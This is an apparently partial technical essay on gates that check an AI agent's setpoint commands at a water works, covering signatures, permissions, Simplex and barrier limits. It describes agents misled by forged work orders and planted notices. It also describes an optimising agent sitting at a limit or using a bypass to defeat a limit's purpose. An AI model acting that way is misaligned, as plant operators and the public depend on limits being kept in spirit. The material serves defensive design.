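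A forged limit record is useful only while some controller still accepts its signature, so the danger for the water works is that a gate from 2026 will still be checking today's kind of signature when somebody learns to forge it. Spies can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them in ten years, but this common argument for hurry does not apply to limit records, because a signature hides nothing. The US government has set a deadline of 2031 for its most important systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures. A town's water works may not fall under that order, but its suppliers probably sell to customers who do.

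### Choosing among the newer algorithms

ML-DSA is the main replacement NIST has standardised. It relies on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain short distances are very hard to find. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that one of its AI models had found on some lattice problems of this kind. A panel of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against ML-DSA, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible. It still matters because it means larger keys add less protection against quantum computers than people had thought. The panel expects the attack to improve, though perhaps not in a way that threatens real systems. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

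Hash-based signatures need no such mathematical structure. To sign a digit from 0 to 15, the signer picks a secret number, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result. The signature for the digit 9 is the secret hashed nine times. Anyone can check it by hashing it six more times and comparing the result with the published value. An intruder could hash the signature once to get a signature for 10, so the signer also signs a total that falls as the digits rise. Raising a digit would then require a signature for a lower total, which the intruder could get only by running the hash backwards. Nobody knows how to do that for a good hash function, even with a quantum computer.

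Each secret is safe for only one signature. LMS keeps a list of the secrets it has used, but restoring a key store from a backup also restores an older list, so a secret could be used twice. SLH-DSA chooses from so many secrets that repeats don't matter, but its signatures are longer. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists further versions of SLH-DSA, still being drafted, for keys that will sign only a limited number of times. These could suit limit records, since a key for them signs perhaps a hundred times a year.

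Algorithms that NIST is still evaluating are a poor choice for a plant, even if their signatures are small. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an Anthropic model found keys that could sign for two test examples of one such candidate, HAWK-256, within a few hours on one server.

The review panel recommends the highest security level that each application can support, and combinations of algorithms that rest on different mathematics. The water works can follow both recommendations. Each holder signs with ML-DSA-87 and with SLH-DSA, and the gate requires all four signatures. An intruder would have to defeat both algorithms, or find a flaw in both of the programs that check the signatures. The signatures total about 25 kilobytes, many times the size of the record, but even an old serial line at 9,600 bits a second transfers them in under half a minute.

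Key stores that let the holders sign with quantum-resistant algorithms may be harder to find than a suitable gate. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype, for example, could sign only with RSA-2048 and ECDSA, and a large quantum computer could forge either kind of signature.

The panel also wants systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) extends this to hardware and firmware. The gate's checking program is software, so a signed update can add a new algorithm. The gate must then refuse the old one, even for a record that names it, or an intruder could keep using the algorithm that had failed. No update can change the code in read-only memory, so the gate will check its software with the algorithm the manufacturer put there until the gate is scrapped. The engineers therefore ask for a hash-based algorithm before they buy.

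## Checking each command before it reaches the equipment

The gate now holds record 8 and must compare every command with it. Checking only the range would miss most of what can go wrong. A command to dose 11 mg/L is within the range, but it is still bad if it names the wrong chemical, repeats an old message, or arrives after a technician has opened the pipe.

### The gate's algorithm

Suppose the dose is 10 mg/L and the agent asks for 11. SCADA sends the gate a message with the sender's name, a message number, the time sent, the gate's serial number, the tag, the value and the unit. A message authentication code covers all these fields. The gate then takes nine steps, and a command that fails any of the first six goes straight to the log.

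1. **Parse.** The gate refuses a message if a field is missing, appears twice or has the wrong form, or if the authentication code does not match.
2. **Identify the device and tag.** The serial number must be the gate's own, and the limit record must list the tag.
3. **Convert the unit.** The gate turns 11 mg/L, or 0.011 g/L, into 110 tenths of a milligram per litre. It refuses any unit that does not measure concentration.
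4. **Check the mode and interlocks.** An interlock is a condition that must hold before equipment may act. Here the works must be in normal production, and a flow reading at most 10 seconds old must show that water is flowing.
5. **Apply each limit.** The gate checks the range, step size, waiting time and cumulative change.
6. **Reject repeats.** The message number must be higher than the last one from that sender, and the message must be at most 10 seconds old. The gate stores the new number.
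7. **Execute.** The gate writes 110 to register 40 in the PLC.
8. **Read back.** It reads register 40 and raises an alarm if the value is not 110.
9. **Log.** It records the command, the result, the reason for any refusal, the readings it used and the version of the limit record.

For step 5, let s be the current setpoint and v the requested one, both in tenths of a milligram per litre. Let t be the number of seconds since the last change, and U the total of the last 24 hours' increases above the reference dose. The gate passes the command only if all four conditions hold:

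- 60 ≤ v ≤ 140
- |v − s| ≤ 10
- t ≥ 600
- U + max(0, v − max(s, 100)) ≤ 30

The last condition counts only the part of a rise that lies above 100, the reference dose.

The gate reads the current value, s, from the PLC, because an agent that supplied s could make any step look small. The gate also handles one command at a time. If the dose were 10 mg/L and the agent asked for 11 at the same moment as an operator asked for 9, each request would be a permitted step, but carrying out both would move the dose by 2 mg/L. Because the gate handles them in turn, the waiting time blocks the second.

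If the power fails after the gate stores the message number but before it writes the value, the command is lost and the sender has to ask again. If the gate wrote the value first, a power failure could leave it with no record of the message, and it could accept the same message again after restarting.

The read-back proves only that the PLC holds the new setpoint. Checking whether the pump delivers 11 kg/h requires a reading from the meter on the chemical line.

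### Eight writes to the dosing setpoint

The log below covers part of one day. The dose starts at 10 mg/L, the flow is 1,000 m³/h, and nobody has raised the dose in the previous 24 hours.

| Write | Time | Command | Result | Dose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Agent asks for 11 mg/L | Passed | 11 mg/L |
| 2 | 09:15 | Agent asks for 13 mg/L | Refused: the step is 2 mg/L and the limit is 1 | 11 mg/L |
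| 3 | 09:20 | Operator means 11.5 mg/L and types 115 | Refused: above 14 mg/L | 11 mg/L |
| 4 | 09:30 | Agent asks for 11.5 kg/h | Refused: not a unit of concentration | 11 mg/L |
| 5 | 09:31 | Agent sends 11.5 mg/L to the chlorine tag | Refused: the tag is not in the record | 11 mg/L |
| 6 | 10:30 | Agent asks for 10 mg/L | Passed | 10 mg/L |
| 7 | 11:00 | Intruder sends an exact copy of write 1 | Refused: message number already used | 10 mg/L |
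| 8 | 14:00:03 | Agent's request for 10.5 mg/L, sent at 13:59:58, arrives | Refused: the works is in maintenance | 10 mg/L |

Of the six refused numbers, only 115 is outside the range. The other five would all be acceptable caustic doses in the right circumstances.

Write 3 is an easy mistake, because the PLC stores 11.5 mg/L as 115. Without the gate, the pump would have run at full speed until the trip acted. Moving the decimal point one place in an allowed dose always puts it outside the range, because the range's maximum is less than ten times its minimum.

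The wrong unit in write 4 is harder to notice. At full flow, 11.5 kg/h and 11.5 mg/L give the same dose, so a gate that ignored units would pass the command and the dose would be right. The error would show only when the flow fell. At 600 m³/h, the agent would send 6.9 kg/h for the same dose, and the gate would treat it as 6.9 mg/L.

Write 7 satisfies every limit. It raises the dose by 1 mg/L, half an hour after the last change, and keeps the day's increases within 3 mg/L. The gate can identify it as a replay only from its message number and time of sending. If the gate accepted replays, the intruder could send another copy each time the agent lowered the dose. Two copies would use up the rest of the day's allowed increase, and the agent could not raise the dose above 10 mg/L if the raw water turned acidic.

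The agent sent write 8 during normal production, and a technician switched the works to maintenance mode two seconds later, while the write was still in the queue. The gate rejects the write because step 4 uses the mode at the moment of execution. A check on entry to the queue would have allowed it.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) instead includes in each permission a hash of the plant or business data that the system read when it approved the action, and nobody can use the permission if those data have changed. This works well for an operating mode, which has a few fixed values. It would work badly for water flow, because a change from 1,000 to 1,001 m³/h would cancel every permission. For measurements that vary continuously, applying the rule again to the latest reading is better.

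### Refusing a command or altering it

Instead of refusing a command, the gate could change it to the nearest allowed value, which engineers call clamping. When the forged work order makes the agent ask for 30 mg/L, the step limit would reduce that to 11. If the agent keeps asking, the dose climbs to 13 mg/L before the cumulative limit stops it. A gate that refuses the command leaves the dose at 10. Clamping therefore gives attackers the largest permitted change in the direction they chose.

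Clamping can also do the opposite of what an honest sender wanted. Suppose the caustic soda dose is 11 mg/L and an operator who wants to raise it to 11.5 types 1.15. Clamping changes the command to 10, the nearest allowed value, which lowers the dose.

The sender may not notice that its value was clamped. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging plant data, has a result code for this, Good_Clamped, which the OPC Foundation's *Common StatusCodes* defines as meaning that the server accepted the value but clamped it. For refusals, the OPC Foundation's *StatusCodes* includes Bad_OutOfRange and Bad_UserAccessDenied. The OPC Foundation requires programs to check the code before using a result, and notes that different "good" codes can carry extra information. If an agent's tool checks only for "good" or "bad", it will report success, and the agent will act as if the dose were 30 mg/L when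 it is 11 mg/L. If the agent then studies how the water responded, it will attribute the effect of a 1 mg/L increase to a 20 mg/L increase.

Operators can have the same trouble. In the vendor forum thread *How to Detect OPC UA Foundation success codes*, JackLin describes screens that clamp the values operators enter and asks how to show them why a value changed. The person who replied doubted that the software provided this information by default.

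A refusal can also mislead people reading a chart. If the chart plots requested doses, it will show 13 mg/L at 09:15, although the dose stayed at 11 mg/L, so SCADA should plot the value that the gate read back. An agent that receives only "failed" may try again or look for another way to make the change.

Giving a reason with each refusal helps agents work within the limits. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 computing tasks under attack. The agents safely completed 9 tasks when refusals carried no structured explanation, 37 when they did, and 55 when the agents also used the reason to make a new plan. At the Korean air-drying plant, one of Joo and Kim's agents tried a forbidden setpoint, was refused, and moved to the permitted one ten seconds later. Another kept asking for changes after it had reached the cumulative limit, until five refusals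 in a row ended the run. An attacker can also learn the limits from the reasons, but the limit record was never secret.

Refusing bad commands may also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, a fixed check before each action raised the agent's success rate because it blocked wrong changes that would have gone unnoticed and made the task impossible.

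Clamping is better when there is no time to ask again. If a drive receives a new speed every 10 milliseconds and one is too high, it should run the motor at the maximum allowed speed, because refusing the command could leave the motor at an outdated speed. Altering commands also has a theoretical advantage. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites classic results that a monitor which can only stop a program can enforce rules of the form "this never happens", while one that can also hold back an action and reinsert it later can enforce more. A gate with this ability could hold a command to start dosing until water was flowing. But a held command can become outdated, as write 8 did.

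The gate at the water works refuses out-of-range requests because the dose changes slowly and a refused agent can send a corrected request within seconds. The gate changes the setpoint itself only when a new limit record puts the current dose out of range, and it reports the change to SCADA.

### A standing range or a permission for each write

Record 8 sets a *standing range*. The agent may send any command that meets the record's conditions, as often as those conditions allow, until the record expires. The alternative is a *single-write permission*, which covers one exact command and expires within seconds.

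The most detailed proposal for industrial equipment is *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft, or working document, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Das notes that plant protocols can authenticate a connection without establishing that anyone authorised a particular write. The draft therefore treats each write as a proposal until it has its own permission.

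To check a command for a dose of 11 mg/L, a program that the agent cannot alter would check the sender, value, mode, interlocks and current policy. It would record its decision and compute a *digest*, a hash of the device, tag, value, unit, mode and other conditions. It would then issue a permission containing the digest and the name of the component allowed to use the permission. In the draft's example, the permission lasts five seconds. The write would travel over the plant's existing protocol with a reference to the permission.

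The last component that can reject a command makes the final check. At the water works, this is the gate, which recomputes the digest from the write it receives. If malicious software has changed 11 to 12 on the way, the digests differ and the gate rejects the write. It also never treats a timeout as approval. If the digests match, the gate marks the permission as used and carries out the write as one indivisible operation, so two copies that arrive together cannot both succeed.

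The digest protects a command from being changed between approval and execution. Under a standing range, an intruder who controls SCADA can change an operator's 10.5 mg/L to 11, and the gate will pass it because 11 is also allowed. A permission for exactly 10.5 prevents that. The approved value could still be wrong, so Das's procedure checks it against a permitted band before issuing the permission.

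Either a program or a person must issue each permission. A program that does this automatically adds no human supervision of the agent. A person could still receive up to 144 requests a day with the ten-minute wait, too many to read carefully. Das allows an agent to propose a write but advises against making it the only approver of a physical action outside the routine band.

As a compromise for routine writes, Das lets a nearby gateway approve values within a set band by itself until a set time. A change of device, mode, band or policy sends the decision back to the full procedure. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes another intermediate design, a signed permission for a named action with a limited number of uses. The permission proves what the issuer allowed, but the gateway still checks whether it has expired or been revoked and how many uses remain.

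The water works uses the standing range for ordinary dosing. Single-write permissions are better suited to rare, consequential commands, such as closing a generator's circuit breaker. They would also have suited the mixing trial. While Record 7 was in force, anyone who could send a command could set the dose to 18 mg/L, but a single-write permission would have allowed that dose to be written only once.

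### When the acknowledgement gets lost

A single-use permission does not guarantee that the action happens only once. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that has a user's approval to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. The system correctly refuses the used permission but then issues a new one for the same approval, so the agent transfers another $500.

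In 10,152 trials where models from three families could not tell whether an action had worked, the agent requested the same action again 39.8 percent of the time. The rate was 58 percent after a lost acknowledgement and 46 percent after a timeout. The proposed remedy is a permanent record of each approval and how much of it remains. Every new permission draws on that record, whatever the permission's number. The system also marks an action as started before sending it and reuses the same reference for a retry, so the receiving device can recognise the repeat. If the device cannot do that, the record limits how many attempts the system admits, but it cannot guarantee that the physical effect happens only once.

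The gate accepts only absolute values for the dose, so a duplicated command doesn't change it twice. Setting the dose to 11 mg/L twice leaves it at 11, whereas sending "raise the dose by 1" twice would raise it by 2. If the PLC's reply is lost, the gate can read register 40 to check whether the write arrived. A retry can still do harm by undoing a reduction that an operator has made in the meantime. The waiting time blocks such a retry for ten minutes, after which the agent should read the current dose before asking again.

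### Stored approvals on an ion trap

A physics laboratory at Duke University has built a system that ties permissions to exact contents. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 control of an experiment that holds single charged atoms in electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. The agent writes its own control programs, and a wrong one could damage the apparatus.

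A filter first screens every requested program for forbidden instructions, then runs it in a simulator that lists each hardware operation, such as setting a voltage or a radio frequency. The filter compares each operation with the limits that the laboratory has set for that device. If every operation passes, the filter issues a permission that works once, for that exact request. If a program uses a device without configured limits, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person. Some hazardous actions always need a person's approval, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

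The simulation is necessary because the experiment's operations are timed in nanoseconds, too fast to check each one separately. However, a program may choose its next operation according to a measurement, and the simulator follows only the outcome in which the light detector counts nothing. The filter therefore cannot confirm that programs that branch in this way are safe, and it rejects those it recognises. The gate at the water works avoids this problem because it checks each write when it arrives, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do after the next reading.

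The filter accepted all 631 legitimate calibration programs in a test set. If those programs were a fair sample of the laboratory's work, the true rate of false refusals is probably below 0.5 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the filter's fixed rules, which involve no language model. Fixed rules make decisions repeatable, but a limit set too tightly can still block legitimate programs, so the result also depends on well-chosen limits. In adversarial tests, the filter blocked every intended action beyond a configured limit, though gaps remained in its screening of code and in the simulator's coverage.

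To save time, the filter stores an approval for each program that passes and approves identical copies without another simulation. These approvals do not expire. If the operator tightens a limit, a program that passed under the old limit can still run until the operator deletes its approval by hand. Wang and colleagues chose this design because simulating every stored program again after each change would take too long during routine tuning.

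At the water works, the same shortcut would let the gate approve 18 mg/L under record 7, store that decision and approve 18 mg/L again under record 8. The version counter would not help, because the gate would never check the new record. Das's draft avoids this by writing the current policy number into each permission and rejecting the permission when the number changes. The ion-trap filter could also store the version of its limits with each approval. It would then have to repeat a simulation only when somebody resubmitted a program approved under earlier limits. The gate doesn't need to store approvals, because checking a dose takes only a few comparisons.

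### A signed message can contain any value

Another Internet-Draft, *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026), focuses on who sent the command. It applies the Agent Trust Transport Protocol to industrial plants. Each agent has a "passport", a signed file that lists the agent's owner, public key, permissions and trust level from 0 to 4. The agent signs every message. A gateway in front of older equipment checks the signature and passport, then translates the command into a protocol such as Modbus.

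The gateway blocks agents at level 0, which are unverified. An agent at level 1 has signed its own passport, one at level 2 is a verified device, one at level 3 has a certificate from the organisation, and one at level 4 keeps its key in hardware. More serious commands require higher levels, and chemical dosing at a water works requires level 4. The draft is inconsistent about a write to a single Modbus register, which requires level 2 in one passage and level 3 in another.

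These levels describe how firmly the plant has established the sender's identity, not how good the sender's judgement is. The agent at the water works could have a genuine level 4 passport and still believe the forged work order and sign a request for 30 mg/L with its own key. The plant would find the signature valid, the message new and the passport in order, because the request really did come from the agent.

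In Sharif's worked example, an agent lowers a boiler's burner setpoint from 850 to 780 °C, and the last of twelve checks is whether the value is within a safe range. But the draft doesn't list range checks among the required gateway functions. The passport has a field for the maximum number of writes per minute but none for a maximum value. A manufacturer could therefore follow the requirements and sell a gateway that lets through a command for 30 mg/L.

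The draft claims that ATTP would have prevented the Oldsmar incident because the gateway would have rejected the intruder's unsigned commands, but this is doubtful on either account of what happened. The operator's own computer would have signed the value if an employee mistyped it, and probably also if an intruder entered it by remotely moving the computer's cursor.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that proving possession of a key does not show that a model chose an action for an authorised purpose. An older, expired draft by Mattsson likewise argues that a secure connection is not enough for controlling actuators, the devices that move physical equipment.

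Authentication is still useful at the gate. Without it, the intruder behind write 7 could have put a new number and time on the copied message. It also makes it possible to log which system sent a command and lets operators shut out a hijacked agent. Sharif wants every gateway to block such an agent within one second of being ordered to.

Both documents are individual drafts with no standing as standards, and both expire at the end of February 2027 unless renewed. Das, an independent inventor, lists a related patent application, which could matter to a manufacturer that wanted to use the design.

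### How long the checks take

A PLC typically repeats its program every 10 to 100 milliseconds, so a slow check could matter. Sharif's draft allows a gateway to add at most 5 milliseconds to each message, or 2 at the strictest of its three levels of conformance. The boiler example takes 1.87 milliseconds, including 1.6 for two signature checks and 0.01 for the range check. Das expects the final check to take "well under 1-5 ms" on the computer that already handles the commands. These are targets and estimates, but Xu and colleagues measured something similar. Their system took an average of 0.92 milliseconds to issue, use and close a permission, and 95 percent of operations finished within 1.41.

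The water works waits 10 minutes between dose changes, so a 5-millisecond delay is negligible there. Inside a control loop, the same delay could take up half of a 10-millisecond cycle. Das therefore keeps the check out of such loops and applies it only to the setpoints that people and agents send to them. Sharif notes that protective relays on power grids must respond in less than a millisecond, so the 1.87-millisecond procedure would be too slow. For such equipment, the draft requires special hardware and passports that the gateway has checked in advance.

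### Permitted values, unauthorised purposes

A command can pass every check and still do something that nobody at the plant wanted. Suppose the next forged document is a memo asking for 13 mg/L until further notice as part of a seasonal programme to protect the pipes. The agent raises the dose to that level in three steps, as record 8 allows, and the trip never acts. The works then uses 312 kg of caustic soda a day instead of 240, which may benefit only the supplier.

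*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) studies this problem in robots. In its example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Station 101. Its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The robot can drive there without hitting anything, so a check for physical safety finds no fault, even though nobody with authority changed the destination.

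The system uses two gates to check each action. One checks that the action is physically safe, and the other compares it with a signed mission, which specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the numerical limits and the period of validity. The system also tracks the source of each piece of information. The robot can use text from its camera when planning, but changing its destination requires a new signature.

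Chepuri and Srivastava planted false instructions in 240 trials with two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an action outside the mission in 23 of its 120 trials, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The authorisation gate refused all 109. No robot moved in these trials, and the result follows largely from the design, because an attack counted as successful only if it changed a field that the signed mission protected. The difference between the models is more informative because it shows how much a plant's safety would depend on its choice of model without the gate.

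The water works can use the same idea only if its engineers can express the purpose of a dose as something a program can check. The robot's command includes the parcel's destination, but a dosing command doesn't include the reason for the dose, so a request for 13 mg/L looks the same whether it comes from acidic water or a forged memo. The engineers could add a condition to the limit record that allows doses above 11 mg/L only while a separate meter shows that the raw water is acidic. A forged memo alone would then not be enough to get a higher dose approved, because it cannot change the meter's reading. Each such condition can also block a legitimate command, for example when the chemists have a good reason that the meter cannot detect.

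Engineers can also forget a condition. In an early run of AuthGuard-R, a robot was supposed to return to its base only if its battery was low, but the signed mission left out this condition. The model proposed a return, and the gate allowed it. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate refused the same action.

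## Separating the limits from the agent's optimisation

A condition missing from the limit record matters more when the agent has a target to meet. An agent that tries every day to cut the plant's running costs may reach the gap without bad intent, whereas an attacker has to look for it. Putting the limits in a separate program, the gate, protects them only partly, because the agent and the gate can still share dependencies.

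### What the agent and the gate can still share

The most obvious shared dependency is a sensor, since one false flow reading misleads both of them.

A shared process model is harder to notice. The water works has a program that predicts the outlet concentration and raises an alarm when the outlet sensor's reading differs by 1 mg/L. If the agent maintained the tank model behind that prediction and had instructions to keep it accurate, it would respond to the growing error from a failed flow meter by adjusting the model until the prediction matched the reading. The agent would be following its instructions, but the alarm that should reveal the fault would not sound. The works therefore gives the agent a copy of the model to adjust and keeps the gate's copy fixed.

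The agent has no account on the gate, but a technician may use the same administrator password for the gate and the SCADA server. If the agent runs maintenance scripts on that server under the technician's account, it may be able to get into the gate as well.

The key holders may share a production target with the agent, and a network drawing won't show this. Suppose the manager who pays for the caustic soda sets the agent's savings target and also supervises the key holders. Once the agent has saved all it can with the minimum at 6 mg/L, the manager will ask why the minimum can't be 5. The gate can't protect the key holders from that pressure, so at least one of the two signatures should come from someone whose budget doesn't depend on where the minimum is set.

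Nuclear regulators have long asked for safety and control to be separate systems, not just separate code. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, argue that splitting a program into modules makes each module simpler but moves the difficulty into the connections between them. They offer this as a conjecture, because nobody has a good measure of complexity. A safety system with almost no connections to the rest avoids this problem, since engineers can check it by itself. At Canada's Darlington nuclear plant, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands. The effort of checking code can grow exponentially with its size, so the difference in effort is probably larger than the difference in size.

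The gate can't be completely isolated, because it has to receive the agent's commands. But engineers can keep the connection narrow, so that nothing the agent produces reaches the gate except short messages with fixed fields.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex design shows what else the separation requires. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents it as a way for factories to install new control software without risking the plant. The paper describes a line manager who refused a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the PLC code had stopped production.

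Simplex has three parts. A complex controller runs the plant well but may contain errors, a simple controller runs it less well but safely, and a switching rule determines which one is used. Only the simple controller and the switching rule need thorough verification. In one demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to put bugs into software balancing an upright pendulum, and they report that no bug made the balancing worse. If an AI agent is the complex controller, the utility can change the model without verifying the other two parts again.

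The switching rule has to act while the simple controller can still keep the plant safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can't stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which satisfy every safety constraint, from *recoverable* ones. From a recoverable state, the simple controller can keep the plant in recoverable states indefinitely.

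At the water works, the simple controller could be a constant dose of 10 mg/L. If the outlet is anywhere between 6 and 14 mg/L, that dose moves it towards 10, so all those states are recoverable. Every ten minutes, the switching rule calculates where the agent's next dose would take the outlet:

- With the outlet at 10 mg/L, the forged order for 30 would take it to 15.7, so the simple controller takes over.
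- A request for 24 would take it to just under 14, so the agent stays in charge.
- If the agent asks for 24 again ten minutes later, the outlet would reach 16.8, and the simple controller takes over.

The outlet never leaves the range, because either the rule has checked the agent's dose or the simple controller is choosing it. This reasoning depends on several conditions:

- The simple controller and the switching rule run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash them and remove the protection.
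- The complex controller can't overwrite their memory or use up their processor time. Sha and colleagues give it a separate address space and a lower priority.
- Every command goes through the safety unit, so the complex controller has no alternate path.
- The plant's state is measurable, and the available commands can control it.
- The model used to predict the next state is accurate enough. Hobbs and colleagues note that when a real system departs significantly from its model, the guarantee no longer holds.

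*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance by checking each backup plan at runtime. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the backup controller fails to produce a new plan, such a system can use the last one that passed. This is useful for aircraft formations, where a good backup is itself complicated, but hardly necessary when the backup is a constant dose.

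The US Air Force uses the same idea with a human as the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Similarly, operators frustrated by a gate that refuses too many good commands may look for a way around it.

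The rule must also specify when the complex controller regains control of the plant. *Unlatched* systems return control as soon as the danger has passed, but the two controllers can then alternate rapidly, which can wear out equipment. *Latched* systems wait for a separate condition, such as an operator's approval. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller regains control once the system is both safe and stable.

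The works can manage without a second controller because any dose from 6 to 14 mg/L keeps the outlet in the same range indefinitely. When the gate refuses a command, the works can safely keep the current dose. The current dose would no longer be a safe fallback if the limit allowed doses that are safe only for a while.

### A limit that moves with the plant

If the outlet concentration starts at 10 mg/L, a dose of 18 mg/L for ten minutes does no harm, because the concentration rises only to 12.3 mg/L. The fixed maximum dose of 14 mg/L forbids this, although the higher dose would help when the raw water turns acidic and the chemists want the outlet concentration to rise quickly. A *control barrier function* can allow the higher dose safely.

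Let c be the outlet concentration and define the remaining margin as h = 14 − c. The rule lets the margin shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h.

The number a sets how fast the agent may use up the margin. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of change also approaches zero, so the outlet can approach 14 but never pass it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the general definition. A function h that is positive or zero in every safe state is a control barrier function if every state has an available command that satisfies such an inequality. A filter passes the agent's command if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does.

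As before, dc/dt = (q/V)(d − c) for a dose d, flow q and tank volume V. The margin changes at the opposite rate, so the rule becomes

−(q/V)(d − c) ≥ −a(14 − c),

which rearranges to

**d ≤ c + (aV/q)(14 − c).**

With V = 500 m³ and a = 4 per hour, the highest permitted doses, in mg/L, are:

| Outlet concentration | Flow 500 m³/h | Flow 1,000 m³/h | Flow 2,000 m³/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 18 | 14 |
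| 12 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 13 | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 15 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

At low flow the tank responds slowly, so a higher dose is safe for the moment. If a disturbance pushes the outlet above its maximum (last row), the permitted dose at the two lower flows falls below 14, which brings the concentration back down faster. The fixed maximum is a special case of the formula, with a equal to q/V.

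At normal flow, an agent that uses the whole allowance raises the outlet from 10 to 13 mg/L in 21 minutes, while a constant dose of 14 mg/L takes 42 minutes. Both figures ignore the step, waiting and cumulative limits, which the engineers would have to loosen to get the faster rise. The same method protects the minimum. With h = c − 6, the lowest permitted dose at normal flow is 12 − c, which is 2 mg/L when the outlet is at 10 mg/L and rises to 6 mg/L when the outlet falls to 6 mg/L.

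A larger a gives the agent more freedom but leaves less time if something breaks. At a = 10 per hour and an outlet of 10 mg/L, the permitted dose is exactly 30, so the gate would pass the forged work order. The gate would then have to keep reducing the dose as the outlet rose. If it failed just after passing the command, the outlet would exceed 14 mg/L in under seven minutes, compared with 21 minutes at a = 4.

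The barrier rule therefore requires the gate to lower the setpoint itself when a dose it has already passed becomes too high, even if the agent sends nothing more. For example, 18 mg/L becomes too high as soon as the outlet rises above 10. The gate did not need to do this under the fixed range, because a dose stayed acceptable once passed. Recalculating every ten minutes would be enough, but with gaps longer than 21 minutes the outlet could exceed its maximum.

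The rule also relies on the measurement of c, which the fixed range does not use. If the outlet sensor sticks at 10 mg/L, the gate keeps permitting 18, and the trip acts after 42 minutes. The PLC already uses the flow, q, to convert the dose into a pump rate, and the gate now also uses it to calculate the limit. If the flow meter reports 1,000 m³/h when the true flow is 400, as in the earlier example, the trip would act after just under 20 minutes, slightly sooner than under the fixed maximum.

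Small errors are less of a problem. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set somewhat larger than intended. Suppose the errors in the flow meter and the chemical meter together make the true dose 8 percent too high. Under the fixed maximum, the outlet could settle at 15.1 mg/L. Under the barrier rule, it would settle at about 14.5 mg/L, because the gate responds to the rising outlet concentration. The moving limit corrects for inaccurate dosing but is vulnerable to a stuck sensor.

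The formula is this simple because the dose directly changes the rate at which c rises. Hobbs and colleagues show that the method needs adjusting for a vehicle that must not hit a wall, because the command sets the vehicle's acceleration and so has no immediate effect on its distance from the wall. The function h must then also include the speed, to leave room for braking.

The works keeps the fixed range in record 8 because its chemists rarely need a rise within the hour and would rather not make the limit depend on another sensor.

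### What optimisation does to a limit

The engineers chose 6 mg/L as the lowest dose they would accept, and human operators kept the dose near 10. An agent told to cut costs will stay at 6, because every reduction saves money. This happens whenever the agent's target leaves out something that the limit protects. If the target also included the cost of damaged pipes, the agent's best dose might be inside the range.

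Operating at the limit exposes errors that used to be harmless. If the flow meter reads 5 percent low and the chemical meter reads 3 percent high, a setpoint of 6 mg/L gives a true dose of 5.5. Nobody would notice this at a setpoint of 10. The engineers allowed for instrument errors at the top of the range because of the trip, but with an optimising agent these errors matter just as much at the bottom. The engineers could sign a minimum of 6.6, which keeps the true dose above 6 despite both errors, or require the dose to average at least 8 over a month.

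An agent may also come to rely on the gate. If the gate changed each forbidden command to the nearest permitted value, an agent minimising a dose could request zero every time. The results would look good until somebody replaced the gate, changed the limits or connected the agent to a plant without a gate. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which controllers that did not account for a filter kept proposing unsafe actions. The filter repeatedly overrode them, and the machine oscillated.

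The agent may also find a different setpoint with the same effect. Suppose the works lets it control a bypass that carries up to 20 percent of the water around the dosing point. With the dose at 6 mg/L and the bypass fully open, both tags are in range, but the mixed water contains only 4.8 mg/L. This saves another fifth of the caustic soda but defeats the purpose of the limit. A limit on the combination would prevent this, but only if an engineer thinks of it. It is safer to leave the bypass off the agent's list until somebody has worked out how it affects the dose.

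### Training with the gate in place

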